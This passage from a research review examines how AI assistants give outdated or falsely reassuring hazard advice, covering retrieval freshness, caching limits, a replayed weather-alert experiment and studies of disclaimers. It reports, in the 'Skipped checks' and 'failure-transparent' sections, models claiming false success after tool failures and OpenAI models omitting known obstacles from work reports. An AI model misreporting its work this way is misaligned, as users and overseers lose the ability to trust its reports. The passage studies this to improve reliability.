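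Zhou and colleagues sorted more than 7,000 failed attempts by cause. In 20%, the model relied on short extracts in the search results without opening the page. In another 15%, it opened the page but read only part of it, such as the first few items of a list, and in 10% it used a poor source, such as a blog instead of an official site. Any of these failures could mislead a hiker who asks about closures, since the relevant closure may be far down a list that the model only partly read, or on a page it never opened.

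A further 20% of failures involved time. Some questions identified a place by a past event but were about the present. One was about which exhibitions were starting "this month" (January 2026) in a city where an institute had opened in October 2025. The model correctly identified the city as Shenzhen but then searched for exhibitions in October. Similarly, someone who asks whether "the road that the landslide blocked in October" is open this week could be told whether it was open in October.

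Adding instructions about time nearly doubled Qwen3-235B's score, though it still got about seven in ten questions wrong. With its original instructions, the model got 16.0% right. Emphasising real-time information raised that to 24.6%, and telling the model to establish the current date and convert words like "yesterday" into calendar dates raised it to 28.2%. A final instruction to keep dates found in search results separate from the current date raised it to 30.6%.

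The researchers also say a stronger instruction of this kind cleared up the confusion in questions like the one about Shenzhen, but the evidence is weak. Accuracy on those questions was 40.4% with the instruction, compared with 40.2% five days earlier without it. On questions with more steps, accuracy fell from 44.1% to 37.3%.

### Putting newer pages first

If models tend to follow whatever page they get, an obvious remedy is to give them a newer one. Ahmed and colleagues tested a ranking rule that scores each document as

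0.5 × similarity to the question + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 for explicit wording about replacement

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. With accurate dates, the rule lowered the share of overturned answers in law and medicine by 4.6 to 10 percentage points, to between 53% and 61%. Without dates, the effect ranged from a 4-point improvement to a slight worsening. With wrong dates, the rule never selected the current document.

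Such a rule would have other weaknesses when applied to hazards. It measures age in years, so Monday's trail report and Friday's would get the same recency score. It can also rank a new page above a more useful one. A blog post from this year with a similarity of 0.5 would score 0.75, while a detailed older route description with a similarity of 0.9 would score 0.45.

*HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) measured the trade-off between filtering out outdated pages and keeping correct ones, using a search engine filled with current and old versions of Wikipedia articles. Ordinary ranking put an outdated document in the top five for 88% of questions and a correct one for 87%. Marking down older documents reduced the share of questions with an outdated document in the top five to 50%, but it also reduced the share with a correct one to 70%. When given one current and one outdated passage,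 Llama 3.1 70B answered 90% of questions correctly with the newer passage first and 75% with the older one first. Qwen2.5 7B answered 42% correctly with the newer passage first and 70% with the older one first, so an order that helps one model can harm another.

Language models can also rank pages themselves, but an invented date can change the order. Fang, Tao and Chen (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, added artificial publication dates to passages and asked seven models to rank them. The dates moved some passages by up to 95 places. A website could therefore benefit from changing the date on an old page every day without updating its content.

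The test closest to a real hazard is *Re³* (Cao, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which collected successive NOAA weather forecasts for the same cities and days. If someone asks about Battle Creek on 1 August, the best document is the latest forecast for that city and day. A more recently issued forecast is no use if it covers 3 August. The system therefore has to distinguish the date in the question, the date the forecast covers and the date it was issued.

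Searching by meaning alone ranked the right forecast first for only 10.9% of questions. Three existing methods that took time into account did so for 46% to 57%. The paper's own method, which learns how much weight to give to time, reached 74.2%. It still ranked the wrong forecast first for about a quarter of questions, even though nearly all the documents had complete dates.

### Limits on reusing stored results

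Better ranking cannot help if the search tool is reading an old copy of the right page. The simplest fix is to download the page every time, but that is slower and costs more. Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, propose a compromise called FreshCache, which sets a different limit for each type of question. It estimates the chance that a stored answer has gone stale as

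1 − 2^(−1.5t/h)

where t is the answer's age and h is the time in which half of the pages behind that type of question change. The factor of 1.5 allows for answers going stale faster than individual pages. FreshCache reuses an answer only if this chance is at most 10%.

The researchers estimated h as 3 hours for live scores and prices, 15 hours for news and 16 days for slow-changing facts such as company policies. Solving the formula for t gives maximum ages of about 18 minutes, 90 minutes and 39 hours. Weather and traffic answers are never stored.

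In a simulation that compared web pages with copies from 24 hours earlier, systems with fixed time limits reused outdated material in 13.5% to 23.1% of cases. FreshCache did so in 3.3%, and a version that learned from examples in 0.1%. These figures overstate the harm, because only about a third of the detected changes would have made an answer wrong, but that share rose to two thirds for questions about traffic, weather and live streams.

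The gains carried over poorly to other questions. On one outside test, 29.2% of the answers the learned version reused were wrong because they were outdated. On another, it classified nearly everything as too risky to reuse.

A search tool could ask a website whether a page has changed and download it only if it has. When Mansoor and colleagues tried this on 53 live pages, only 11.3% of the servers confirmed that nothing had changed, and most of the others sent the whole page again. Websites can also state how long others may reuse a page. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI's and xAI's services ignored all 19 settings tested, and that Anthropic's began to respect the strictest one on the test pages only in mid-October 2026. A ranger station that marks its conditions page "do not store" therefore cannot count on assistants to fetch the current version.

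A rule against storing weather answers fails if the software misclassifies the question. If it treated "Can we cross at the ford?" as a question about unchanging geography, FreshCache's formula would let it reuse an answer for about two days.

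## An experiment with real weather alerts

None of the experiments on outdated pages used official alerts. The closest test of what happens when an assistant has no access to them began with a chance observation. Fadurudeen (2026), in *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, describes testing Stormwise, his program for giving voice assistants severe-weather advice, during a flash flood warning in Tucson, Arizona. Stormwise normally fetches alerts from the National Weather Service. For comparison, he ran a version that received only the season and the current weather. That version stated that there were no active alerts, when the Weather Service had issued two.

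A single mistake does not show how common such mistakes are, so Fadurudeen recorded real alerts and replayed them to a model under controlled conditions.

### How the replay worked

From 19 to 23 October 2026, a logging program checked 61 American cities and six foreign ones every ten minutes and saved any alerts, along with hourly weather readings. Fadurudeen turned these records into 117 cases. An alert was active in 69 cases, 32 came from American cities with no alert, and 16 came from foreign cities, which the Weather Service does not cover. Each case contains the alerts and weather for one place at one moment, so a model can receive them later as if they were current.

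One model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered every case in five set-ups:

- **Full app:** the model got the alerts and Stormwise's own instructions. One sentence told it what to do if there were no active alerts, which was to say so plainly and briefly and not to invent urgency.
- **Alerts with a plain prompt:** the model got the same alerts, but neutral instructions without that sentence.
- **No alerts:** the model got the neutral instructions and the weather readings only.
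- **No alerts, told to disclose:** this added an instruction to say that it could not see live alerts and to point to official sources.
- **Bare question:** the model was asked only what to do to prepare in that place.

In the first four set-ups, the model had to fill in a form with a main concern, a severity from "none" to "extreme", a list of steps and its reasoning. Where it had alerts, it got each one's name, severity, urgency, area and headline, but not the full text or the official instructions.

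The sample leaves out most of the worst weather. The logging computer was in sleep mode for 77% of the period, so it probably missed many short-lived alerts, such as flash flood and tornado warnings. The 69 alert cases include 21 coastal, 13 flood and 11 air quality cases, but only five severe thunderstorm cases. Nine of the 69 had the Weather Service's "severe" rating and none had "extreme". Some cases repeat the same alert, so the sample covers 59 separate events.

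The results therefore mostly concern advisories, where a calm answer would usually do less harm than during a tornado. The error rate could be higher or lower for other hazards. A model without alerts might infer a hurricane from the wind readings, but rain upstream can cause a flash flood while the sky is clear at the user's location.

### Calm answers while an alert was active

Fadurudeen read all 342 answers to the alert cases and sorted them by hand. He counted an answer as false reassurance if it denied that there was an alert or a hazard. The table leaves out the bare question.

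| Type of answer | Full app | Alerts, plain prompt | No alerts | No alerts, told to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False reassurance | 0 | 0 | 26 | 31 |
| Played down the alert | 3 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Covered a different hazard | 4 | 2 | 19 | 13 |
| Dealt with the right hazard | 58 | 65 | 17 | 9 |
| Disclosed that it could not see alerts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| No useful answer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 66 | 69 | 69 | 69 |

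Without alerts, 26 of 69 answers (38%) were falsely reassuring. They described calm conditions or said there was no immediate threat, but none repeated the flat denial from Tucson. Such answers are harder for a user to challenge because their description of the current weather may well be true. The denial may not have recurred because Fadurudeen removed the phrase "no active alerts right now" from the plain versions, in case it was prompting the error. Stormwise's original form had included it as an example of a main concern.

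Giving the model the alerts eliminated false reassurance in this sample, but zero cases in 66 or 69 is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 5%.

When asked the bare question, the model gave no false reassurance either, but only because it replied to all 69 alert cases by asking what the user was preparing for. The calm answers came from set-ups that required the model to fill in a form about the weather. An app that requires a finished assessment may get one even when the model lacks the information to make it.

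### The instruction to disclose

Instructing an assistant to admit the gap in its knowledge is easier than giving it a live source, but it was a poor substitute in the full test. With the instruction, 31 of 69 answers (45%) were falsely reassuring, more than without it. A pilot of 16 cases had found no false reassurance.

That increase could easily be chance. Because both set-ups used the same cases, the usual test looks only at the cases where their results differ. With the instruction, 14 answers became falsely reassuring and 9 stopped being so. The test statistic is

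(|14 − 9| − 1)² / (14 + 9) = 0.70

and it would have to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the usual 5% level. For the effect of adding alerts to the plain prompt, where 26 answers improved and none got worse, it is 24.04. An approximate 95% interval for the effect of the instruction runs from a 6-point fall in false reassurance to a 21-point rise. A small benefit is therefore possible, but a large one is unlikely for this model and prompt.

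Only 12 of the 69 answers disclosed that the model could not see alerts. Fadurudeen classified all of these as disclosures, even if they also described the weather as calm, so the true number of reassuring answers could be as high as 43. The finding changes little if answers that played down the alert also count as false reassurance, with totals of 33 without the instruction and 34 with it.

The form may be part of the reason, because its severity scale had no "unknown" option and a model that had no access to alerts still had to choose a level. Such an option would be easy to add, but the experiment did not include one.

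### Warnings on quiet days

An assistant could avoid false reassurance by warning about everything. Fadurudeen used the 32 American cases that had no alert to check for false alarms. The first count included every case where the model chose a severity above "none", and the second included only those where it chose "moderate" or higher.

| Set-up | Above "none" | "Moderate" or higher |
|---|---|---|
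| Full app | 0 of 32 (0%) | 0 of 32 (0%) |
| Alerts, plain prompt | 28 of 32 (87.5%) | 1 of 32 (3.1%) |
| No alerts | 31 of 32 (96.9%) | 15 of 32 (46.9%) |
| No alerts, told to disclose | 32 of 32 (100%) | 15 of 32 (46.9%) |

By the looser count, a model with access to alerts but a plain prompt gave almost as many false alarms as a model without access. By the stricter count, it gave about as few as the full app, because 27 of its 28 false alarms were "minor". Access to alerts therefore removed nearly all the more serious false alarms, and Stormwise's instructions reduced the minor ones.

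Suppose a city has an alert on 5 days in 100. At these rates, the model with alerts and a plain prompt would report some concern on about 83 of the 95 quiet days (those without an alert), but moderate or worse concern on only about 3. The model without alerts would report that level of concern on about 45 quiet days. A user could learn very little from a warning that appears on nearly half of all quiet days. Field research on official warnings has studied the separate question of whether people would start to ignore such a warning.

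Fadurudeen then recorded a prediction and tested how much of the difference came from the sentence saying there were no active alerts. Adding it to the plain prompt cut false alarms from 28 to 10 out of 32. Removing it from the full app's instructions raised them only from 0 to 1. The sentence helps a sparse prompt a lot, but something else in the full instructions has much the same effect, and the experiment does not identify what. A developer who copied the sentence into another app could not assume that it would eliminate false alarms.

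### "No alert found" and "alerts not checked"

Fadurudeen concludes from these results that an assistant should say whether "no alert found" or "alerts not checked" applies. The first means that a program queried the responsible authority about the right place at a known time and got an empty list. The second applies when the app has no alert feed, the feed failed to respond, or the feed does not cover the place.

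A model may be unable to distinguish these situations. If an app omits the alerts section when it has nothing to put there, the model gets the same text whether the check failed or found no alerts. Stormwise avoids one version of this problem by marking foreign cities as "unsupported". An empty list for Chennai would be accurate but useless, because the US Weather Service does not issue alerts for India.

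BEACON, a wildfire evacuation app described in *Multilingual Agent System for Inclusive Wildfire Evacuation Guidance* (Kulkarni, Tong and colleagues, 2026), uses both approaches. Its prompt includes a notice either that the app has loaded a safe route or that it could not compute one, in which case the model must direct the user to call 911. But when the app looks up stored information about the user, it leaves that part of the prompt blank whether the lookup fails or finds nothing. This shortcut is reasonable for a user's preferences but would be dangerous for evacuation orders.

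"No alert found" also does not mean there is no danger, because the authority may not have issued its warning yet. If the app says "The Weather Service had no active alerts for Tucson at 3:10 p.m.", the user learns what it checked and when, without being promised that the wash is safe to cross.

The app can also fail after it has fetched the alerts. Four of the 585 calls in the main experiment returned no usable answer. All four were in the full app, and three were during alerts. Stormwise limited each reply to 500 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. When Fadurudeen ran the failing cases again, the replies used 439 to 488 tokens, so he thinks normal variation had pushed the originals over the limit. Until someone raises the limit, which is a one-line change, a few users under complicated alerts will get no guidance.

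### Test messages and the search for phrases

All ten tsunami cases in an early version of the dataset were practice messages with "Test" in the status field. Fadurudeen noticed only because he read an answer in which the model correctly dismissed one as a test. He then removed every message whose status was not "Actual".

At the time of the study, Stormwise did not check the status field, so it could still have presented a tsunami drill to a user as real. The model's good judgement in one answer is a poor safeguard, because the app does not pass that field to the model. An ordinary line of code can filter out test alerts before they reach the model.

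Fadurudeen first measured the errors with a program that searched the answers for set phrases. It flagged 21 of the 342 answers, but only 4 of those were among the 57 cases of false reassurance he found by hand. The program also reversed the result on disclosure. By its count, the instruction cut false reassurance from 21.7% to 5.8%, which would have suggested that developers without an alert feed could reduce the problem with the instruction alone. A company that monitors its assistant for phrases such as "no active alerts" could reach the same wrong conclusion, because most of the reassuring answers used other words.

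The hand labels also have weaknesses. Fadurudeen was the only rater, and he had built the app and entered it in a competition with prize money. In a first pass with a simple yes-or-no label, he marked 6 of the full app's 66 answers (9.1%) as false reassurance. On rereading, he decided that these answers had named the hazard and either played it down or handled it properly. He then wrote the more detailed categories, and the app's false-reassurance rate fell to zero. He hid which set-up each answer came from while labelling, but an answer that cites a particular warning reveals its set-up.

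Changing the categories after seeing a result is risky, and he discloses that he did it, but the change affects the app's exact score more than the main comparison. Even 9.1% would be far below 38%, and the plain prompt with alerts, which was not the version he had entered, also produced no false reassurance.

The labels do not measure the quality of the advice. An answer could mention the flood warning but recommend a dangerous route, and it would still not count as false reassurance. Adding a second rater and a score for the advice would improve the next version more than adding another hundred October cases.

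### Why a similar instruction worked elsewhere

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, got much better results by instructing the model to be open about failure. They wrote 100 tasks in which a tool had already failed. For example, a web page would not load, an attachment was missing or data were out of date. The model replied after seeing the user's request and the failed result. Human raters checked the replies for "false success", an unsupported claim that the action or task had succeeded.

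The researchers compared three sets of instructions. The baseline instruction was to give an accurate and helpful answer. The second set prohibited the model from claiming to have seen, checked or finished something when it had not, and instructed it to disclose the problem. The third, called the "evidence contract", required four labelled parts: status, evidence, limitation and next action.

| Model | Baseline | Told to be transparent | Evidence contract |
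|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0% | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 15.5% | 6.5% | 0.5% |
| Ministral 8B 3.0 | 29.5% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Nemotron Super 3 | 26.5% | 20.5% | 2.0% |
| All six | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |

The share of useful answers also rose, from 74.9% at baseline to 98.8% with the contract, so the models were not just refusing everything. But a tool had failed in every task, so the experiment doesn't show whether the contract would make a model hesitate when its tools had worked. That kind of problem appeared on the quiet days in the weather experiment.

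Fadurudeen has no firm explanation for why the two instructions had different effects. The most likely one is that Zhu and colleagues always showed the model the failure, whereas the alerts in the weather experiment were missing without any error message. When Zhu and colleagues put neutral requests to the first three models they tested, false success was already near zero at baseline. Most of the errors came when the user demanded a choice or asked the model to hide the failure. In the weather experiment, even ordinary cases with silently missing alerts produced false reassurance 38% of the time.

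Another experiment supports this explanation. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) deliberately broke tools while six models did tasks such as booking travel and managing files. The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where nothing was broken, so the 58.8% overstates how many wrong values they caught. An added instruction to check each result did not improve detection. A missing alert is probably even harder to notice, because there is no value to check.

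The wording may matter too. Fadurudeen's instruction asked the model to add a statement about what it could not see, while Zhu and colleagues told the model not to claim anything it had not observed. A model could follow Fadurudeen's instruction and still call the weather calm, but the instruction from Zhu and colleagues would rule that out. The evidence contract also gave the limitation its own place in the answer, which Stormwise's form did not have.

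Finally, the two studies used different models. The transparency instruction almost eliminated false success in Claude Sonnet 5 but barely helped Nemotron. The other study's finding that a different instruction did not help one model is consistent with that variation.

A follow-up could test these explanations by replaying the same 69 alert cases with an explicit message that the alert service is unavailable, with a compulsory field for limitations, with both, and with neither. Until someone runs this test, the safest design is for the app to tell the model explicitly when an alert check has failed. That should help, although the evidence comes from other tasks.

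### Skipped checks and omitted obstacles

Stormwise fetches alerts with ordinary code before the model starts work, so the model cannot skip this step. General assistants usually let the model decide whether to look something up. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) measured what can go wrong in that case, using 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and property. In 750 tasks, the model needed a tool, and the tool returned a value deliberately different from the one the model was likely to give from memory. The other 250 had the same tools available but needed none.

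The best of 19 models, Grok-4.3, called the right tool and used its result in 86.3% of the tasks that needed one. It made no valid tool call in 11.8%, ignored the result in 1.7% and invented details in 0.1%. Fetching the data automatically would eliminate the missing and invalid calls, which were most of this model's failures. Llama 3.1 8B would still have a serious problem, since it ignored the result in 30.4% of tasks.

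That smaller Llama model also called a tool in 98.4% of the tasks that needed none. Soni treats this as a fault, which it is for a sum or a definition. But an unnecessary check for weather alerts does little harm, while skipping a needed one can be dangerous, so a developer should accept many more unnecessary checks than skipped ones. Models may also often ignore tool results for some hazards. They ignored them most often in finance, where Soni suggests that models rely on plausible figures they remember instead of the new ones. The same could happen with snow depths and river levels, though the benchmark has no tasks about the outdoors.

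Newer models do not necessarily report such problems better. In its "Blocker Deception" evaluation, OpenAI tested whether its November 2026 models admit to obstacles in their work, such as a missing file (*GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's summary that both models did about as well as their predecessor on most alignment tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI reports in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions.

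Those tests concern work tasks, and a model that doesn't report a missing file might still mention a failed alert check. But the finding is a reason not to rely on the model alone to mention it. If an app detects that its alert request failed, it can display a notice beside the answer, whatever the model writes.

### When more data helps

Access to alerts made a large difference in the weather experiment, but extra data does not always improve answers. *AI4Fire* (Zhao, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models on five wildfire tasks, each with and without one extra source of information.

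A tool for searching the fire database raised every model's accuracy on questions about historical fires from at most 16% to at least 88%. The models were also asked to predict how many staff a fire would need the next day. Giving them up to six similar days from earlier fires as examples made the forecasts worse in five of the six models, although the change was clear in only three. Two models mostly copied the middle value of the examples. With or without examples, none of the six did better than assuming that tomorrow's staffing would equal today's. A later version with better-matched examples removed most of the added error, but the four commercial models did only about as well as they had with no examples.

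In a third task, the models looked for smoke in camera images. Adding an earlier, smoke-free picture from the same camera helped each model find between 4 and 21 more of the 112 smoky scenes, but four of the six also raised more false alarms on clear ones. Part of the gain in detection may have come from clues in the timing of the pictures, since it shrank but did not disappear when the researchers removed those clues.

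The database contained the answers to the questions, whereas the past fires and the earlier pictures still required judgement. Similarly, an active flood warning contains the authority's conclusion, and the model only has to pass it on. If the model has only the current temperature, wind and rain, it must work out whether a flood is coming. In Fadurudeen's set-ups without alerts, the models had those readings and still gave calm answers during more than a third of the alerts. A hiking app that adds live weather but no official alerts could therefore look up to date while missing the most important information.

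## Experiments on how people take uncertainty, disclaimers and referrals

An assistant might end its answer about a coastal path with "this may be out of date, so check the official page", a warning that the model in the weather experiment usually failed to give. The warning protects a walker only if the walker takes the doubt seriously, opens the page and understands it. Researchers have tested parts of these steps, mostly on students and paid online participants answering questions about snow, medicine or trivia.

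### Deciding with a probability

In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) asked people to decide whether to salt roads, using forecasts of the overnight low. Some participants got only a single temperature, while others also got the probability that the temperature would fall to the threshold for salting. Those who got the probabilities made better decisions in economic terms, trusted the forecasts more, and were less affected when a forecast turned out wrong.

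A later experiment from the same laboratory shows why a probability helps. Burgeno and Joslyn (2023), in *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users’ Trust*, had 398 psychology students advise schools on whether to close for snow, 130 times each. Closing cost 2 points. Staying open cost nothing unless six inches or more fell, in which case it cost 6 points, and the students could exchange leftover points for cash. If the probability of six inches is p, staying open costs 6p points on average, so closing is better when

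p > 2/6, or about 33%

A precaution is worth taking when the probability of harm exceeds the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it prevents. If a forecast of four inches also gives a 40% chance of six inches or more, closing is the better choice, because staying open loses 2.4 points on average. Without that probability, the same forecast seems to favour staying open. Students who were given probabilities made better decisions.

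LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, found the same benefit across a range of weather and climate decisions, although the best way to express the uncertainty varied. He also suggests that people ignore warnings because a precaution is a small, certain loss, the danger is a large, possible one, and people tend to gamble when both options look like losses. In a classic experiment about a disease threatening 600 people, 72% of participants preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same options were described in terms of deaths instead of lives saved, only 22% preferred the certain outcome. A hiker who has driven three hours to a trailhead may also see turning back as a certain loss.

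The probabilities have to be reliable, however. In an earlier experiment that Burgeno and Joslyn describe, the predicted outcome happened half the time whatever probability the forecast gave, and adding probabilities made no difference. An assistant seldom has the data to reliably estimate the probability that a particular path has closed since June, and an invented number could do harm. But "this may be out of date" doesn't give the walker a probability to compare with a threshold. Giving the date of the information is a reasonable compromise, because the assistant may know it and the walker can judge what it means for a river or a permit.

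### When the advice changes

An assistant that uses a live source will sometimes contradict its earlier answer. Forecasters have the same problem, and some hesitate to publish revisions because they fear losing the public's trust. In two earlier studies from Joslyn's laboratory, participants did trust forecasts less when the second differed from the first.

In the school-closure experiment, by contrast, revised forecasts raised trust, and more so for students who also got probabilities. For each decision, the students saw Monday's and Tuesday's forecasts of Wednesday's snow, taken from historical records. Burgeno and Joslyn suggest that the revisions made students more aware of the uncertainty and more cautious. The earlier studies had used small, tightly controlled revisions, which may explain the difference, but the conflicting results are not a firm basis for a rule.

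The harm from inaccuracy is better established. Wrong forecasts also reduced trust in this experiment, and in an earlier comparison they damaged it more than inconsistent forecasts did. An assistant that withheld a correction to look consistent would therefore take the larger risk.

Two features of the experiment limit what it implies for chatbots. Students rated how much they trusted each forecast to help them decide, not whether they trusted the forecaster's honesty or motives. They also knew which day each forecast came from, so they could treat Tuesday's as a replacement for Monday's. But when ChatGPT gave the BBC two different times for low water at Sully Island, the tide times had not changed, and a user had no reason to prefer the second answer. An assistant that changes its advice should therefore explain what has changed and when.

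### "I'm not sure, but"

Chatbots usually express doubt in words. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. In two groups, half of the AI's answers began by expressing doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but..."). Everyone could use other sources.

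| Group | Same answer as the AI | Correct | Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | Willingness to use the AI (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – | – |
| AI without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.95 | 3.25 |
| AI with general doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.80 | 3.36 |
| AI with first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% | 3.66 | 2.91 |

Doubt expressed in the first person raised people's accuracy by about nine percentage points, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong answers. Doubt expressed in general terms produced smaller changes, which could be due to chance.

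The researchers placed the doubts at random, so doubtful answers were no more likely to be wrong than confident ones. In the first-person group, people got 75.7% of the questions right when the AI expressed doubt and 73.6% when it did not, but the difference was not significant. The improvement therefore seems to have come from greater caution towards the system as a whole. That caution helps when the system is wrong half the time, but it could do harm when the system is nearly always right. An assistant would give people better guidance than the random doubts did if it expressed doubt about today's river level but not about the signs of hypothermia.

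The group with no AI did at least as well as any other, and 93% of its answers drew on the participant's own internet search. Among people who saw the AI's answers with no expression of doubt, the figure was 19%. If hikers react the same way, an assistant may replace a search that would have led them to the ranger station's page. Expressing doubt in the first person partly reversed the drop in searching. In the group shown this wording, people searched for 34% of the questions where the AI expressed doubt and 23% of the others.

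The choice of phrase can matter much more than these results suggest. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on answers with different openings, including 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I would answer it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". Every figure in the list is a multiple of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences mean little. The drop to 4% is still far larger than the one in the medical experiment, where the full explanation and references that followed may have outweighed the doubtful opening.

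Companies also have a commercial reason to avoid first-person expressions of doubt. People who saw them were less willing to use the system again, even though they got more answers right.

### Disclaimers on every answer

A standard disclaimer is easier to add because the company can attach the same sentence to every answer. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested one that told people to verify the information because the assistant might not know their full situation. In the experiment, 400 online participants answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. They answered first alone, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o that might be good or bad.

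The main measure divides the share of people who followed good advice by the share who followed bad advice. A value of 1 means people could not tell good advice from bad. The table gives results for the logic questions, counting only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

| Form of the advice | Followed good advice | Rejected bad advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
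| With the disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
| With the answer only implied | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |

The disclaimer was the only change that significantly improved the ratio (p = 0.04), and it did not do so for the jars. Three changes and two tasks gave at least six chances to find an improvement, and six independent tests have a 26% chance of producing at least one "significant" result by luck. The finding is encouraging but needs repeating.

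The researchers had also asked participants not to consult outside sources, so nobody could do what the disclaimer recommended. The disclaimer could only make them think harder about the advice. That may help with a logic puzzle, but a walker would need to check an outside source to learn whether the council closed a path yesterday.

A smaller experiment found no reliable effect from moving a disclaimer or making it bold. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, collected 378 ratings from 52 people who read short pieces of advice with a disclaimer at the top, at the end or not at all. On a scale of 1 to 5, people rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.40 when it was in bold at the end, and at 3.12 when there was no disclaimer. Because the score was so high even without a disclaimer, these ratings are weak evidence of how much disclaimers influence people.

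One of Todkar's participants said the disclaimer increased their confidence because it made the AI seem aware of its limits. This comment cannot establish the claim in the paper's subtitle that disclaimers create overconfidence, but it suggests that an honest-sounding disclaimer could make an outdated answer more persuasive, which is worth testing.

### Stating what is unknown, and since when

The disclaimer "This information may be inaccurate" applies equally to the boiling point of water and to the depth of a ford this morning. An assistant could be more specific and say, "My information about this path is from June. I have not checked whether it has closed since." A walker would then know which part of the answer to check and how old the information is.

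None of these experiments tested a statement about the age of information. The first-person expressions of doubt in the medical experiment were about particular answers, but they came with no reason or date. The closest observation is from *Sword and Shield* (2025), a study of how people use chatbots to deal with disinformation. Participants noticed that some of the chatbot's answers were outdated or incorrect, and their trust in it fell. They found the problem themselves, so the study does not show how they would have reacted if the chatbot had warned them first.

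A specific statement will probably work better. A walker can act on it, and an assistant would not need to attach it to every answer, so people should be slower to start ignoring it. Bo and colleagues similarly suggest showing disclaimers only where errors are especially common. But a date can falsely reassure people. "June" may sound recent to someone in August who doesn't know that a storm washed out the bridge in July.

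Researchers could test how disclaimers affect people's decisions by asking them to choose between two trails, one of which has closed since the date of the assistant's information. Different groups would see no disclaimer, a general one, one that gives the date of the information, or a dated one with a link to current closures. Researchers would then measure how many people in each group checked the closures and how many chose the closed trail. If 26% checked after a general disclaimer and 40% after a dated one, about 175 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

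### How many people open the sources

The effect of a referral depends on how many people follow it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. An AI answered each question first and was wrong half the time. Its answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without three links to real and mostly accurate sources.

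| What came with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to accept any answer, while sources helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

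Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a source link, and 45 clicked at least one every time they could. Participants opened a source for 26% of the answers that had any. When the AI's answer was wrong, they reached the right answer 37% of the time if they opened a source and 24% of the time if they didn't. People who click may be more careful to begin with, which could explain some of this difference.

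The AI gave wrong answers with sources 616 times, and people opened a source in 154 of those cases. They ended with the right answer in 37% of the 154, or about 57 cases. People therefore both opened a source and got the question right in only about 9% of the 616 cases.

Click rates also depend heavily on the setting. In a smaller study reported in the same paper, participants thought aloud as they worked and clicked on sources 64% of the time. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, people clicked a link for 31% to 35% of the AI's answers but reported relying on their own reading of the sources for 64% to 72%. Some may have counted reading the list of links as reading the sources, and one participant wrote that a link title matching the AI's answer was enough. That habit would be risky when checking a trail, because an old page headed "Trail open" would seem to confirm an outdated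 answer. All these rates come from people who knew they were in a study, so they are a poor guide to how often people click at home.

People who check a chatbot's answer may still give it too much weight. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but many still relied on the chatbot. They saw its answer first and tended to judge later sources against it. Visiting more websites did not predict greater accuracy.

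*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of this research, distinguishes features that make an answer easier to check from those that make it look more authoritative. A link can do both, and some participants in the experiment with sources found answers more credible just because they included links. A link to the current status of the hiker's trail makes an answer easier to check, while a link to the park's home page mostly makes it look more authoritative, since the hiker still has to find the closures.

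### Short answers and long explanations

The same experiment offers a way to compare a short answer that has links with a longer one. When the AI supplied sources, adding an explanation increased acceptance of right answers by 6.5 percentage points and of wrong answers by 8.7. Let q be the share of the AI's answers that are right. The explanation does more good than harm if

6.5q > 8.7(1 − q)

which is true when q is above 57%. Most assistants are more accurate than that, so for ordinary questions the explanation is worth including.

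The formula treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Wrongly rejecting an open path costs a walker an afternoon, while wrongly accepting a flooded one could cost a life. If accepting a wrong answer does k times as much harm, the explanation is worth including only if q is above

8.7k / (6.5 + 8.7k)

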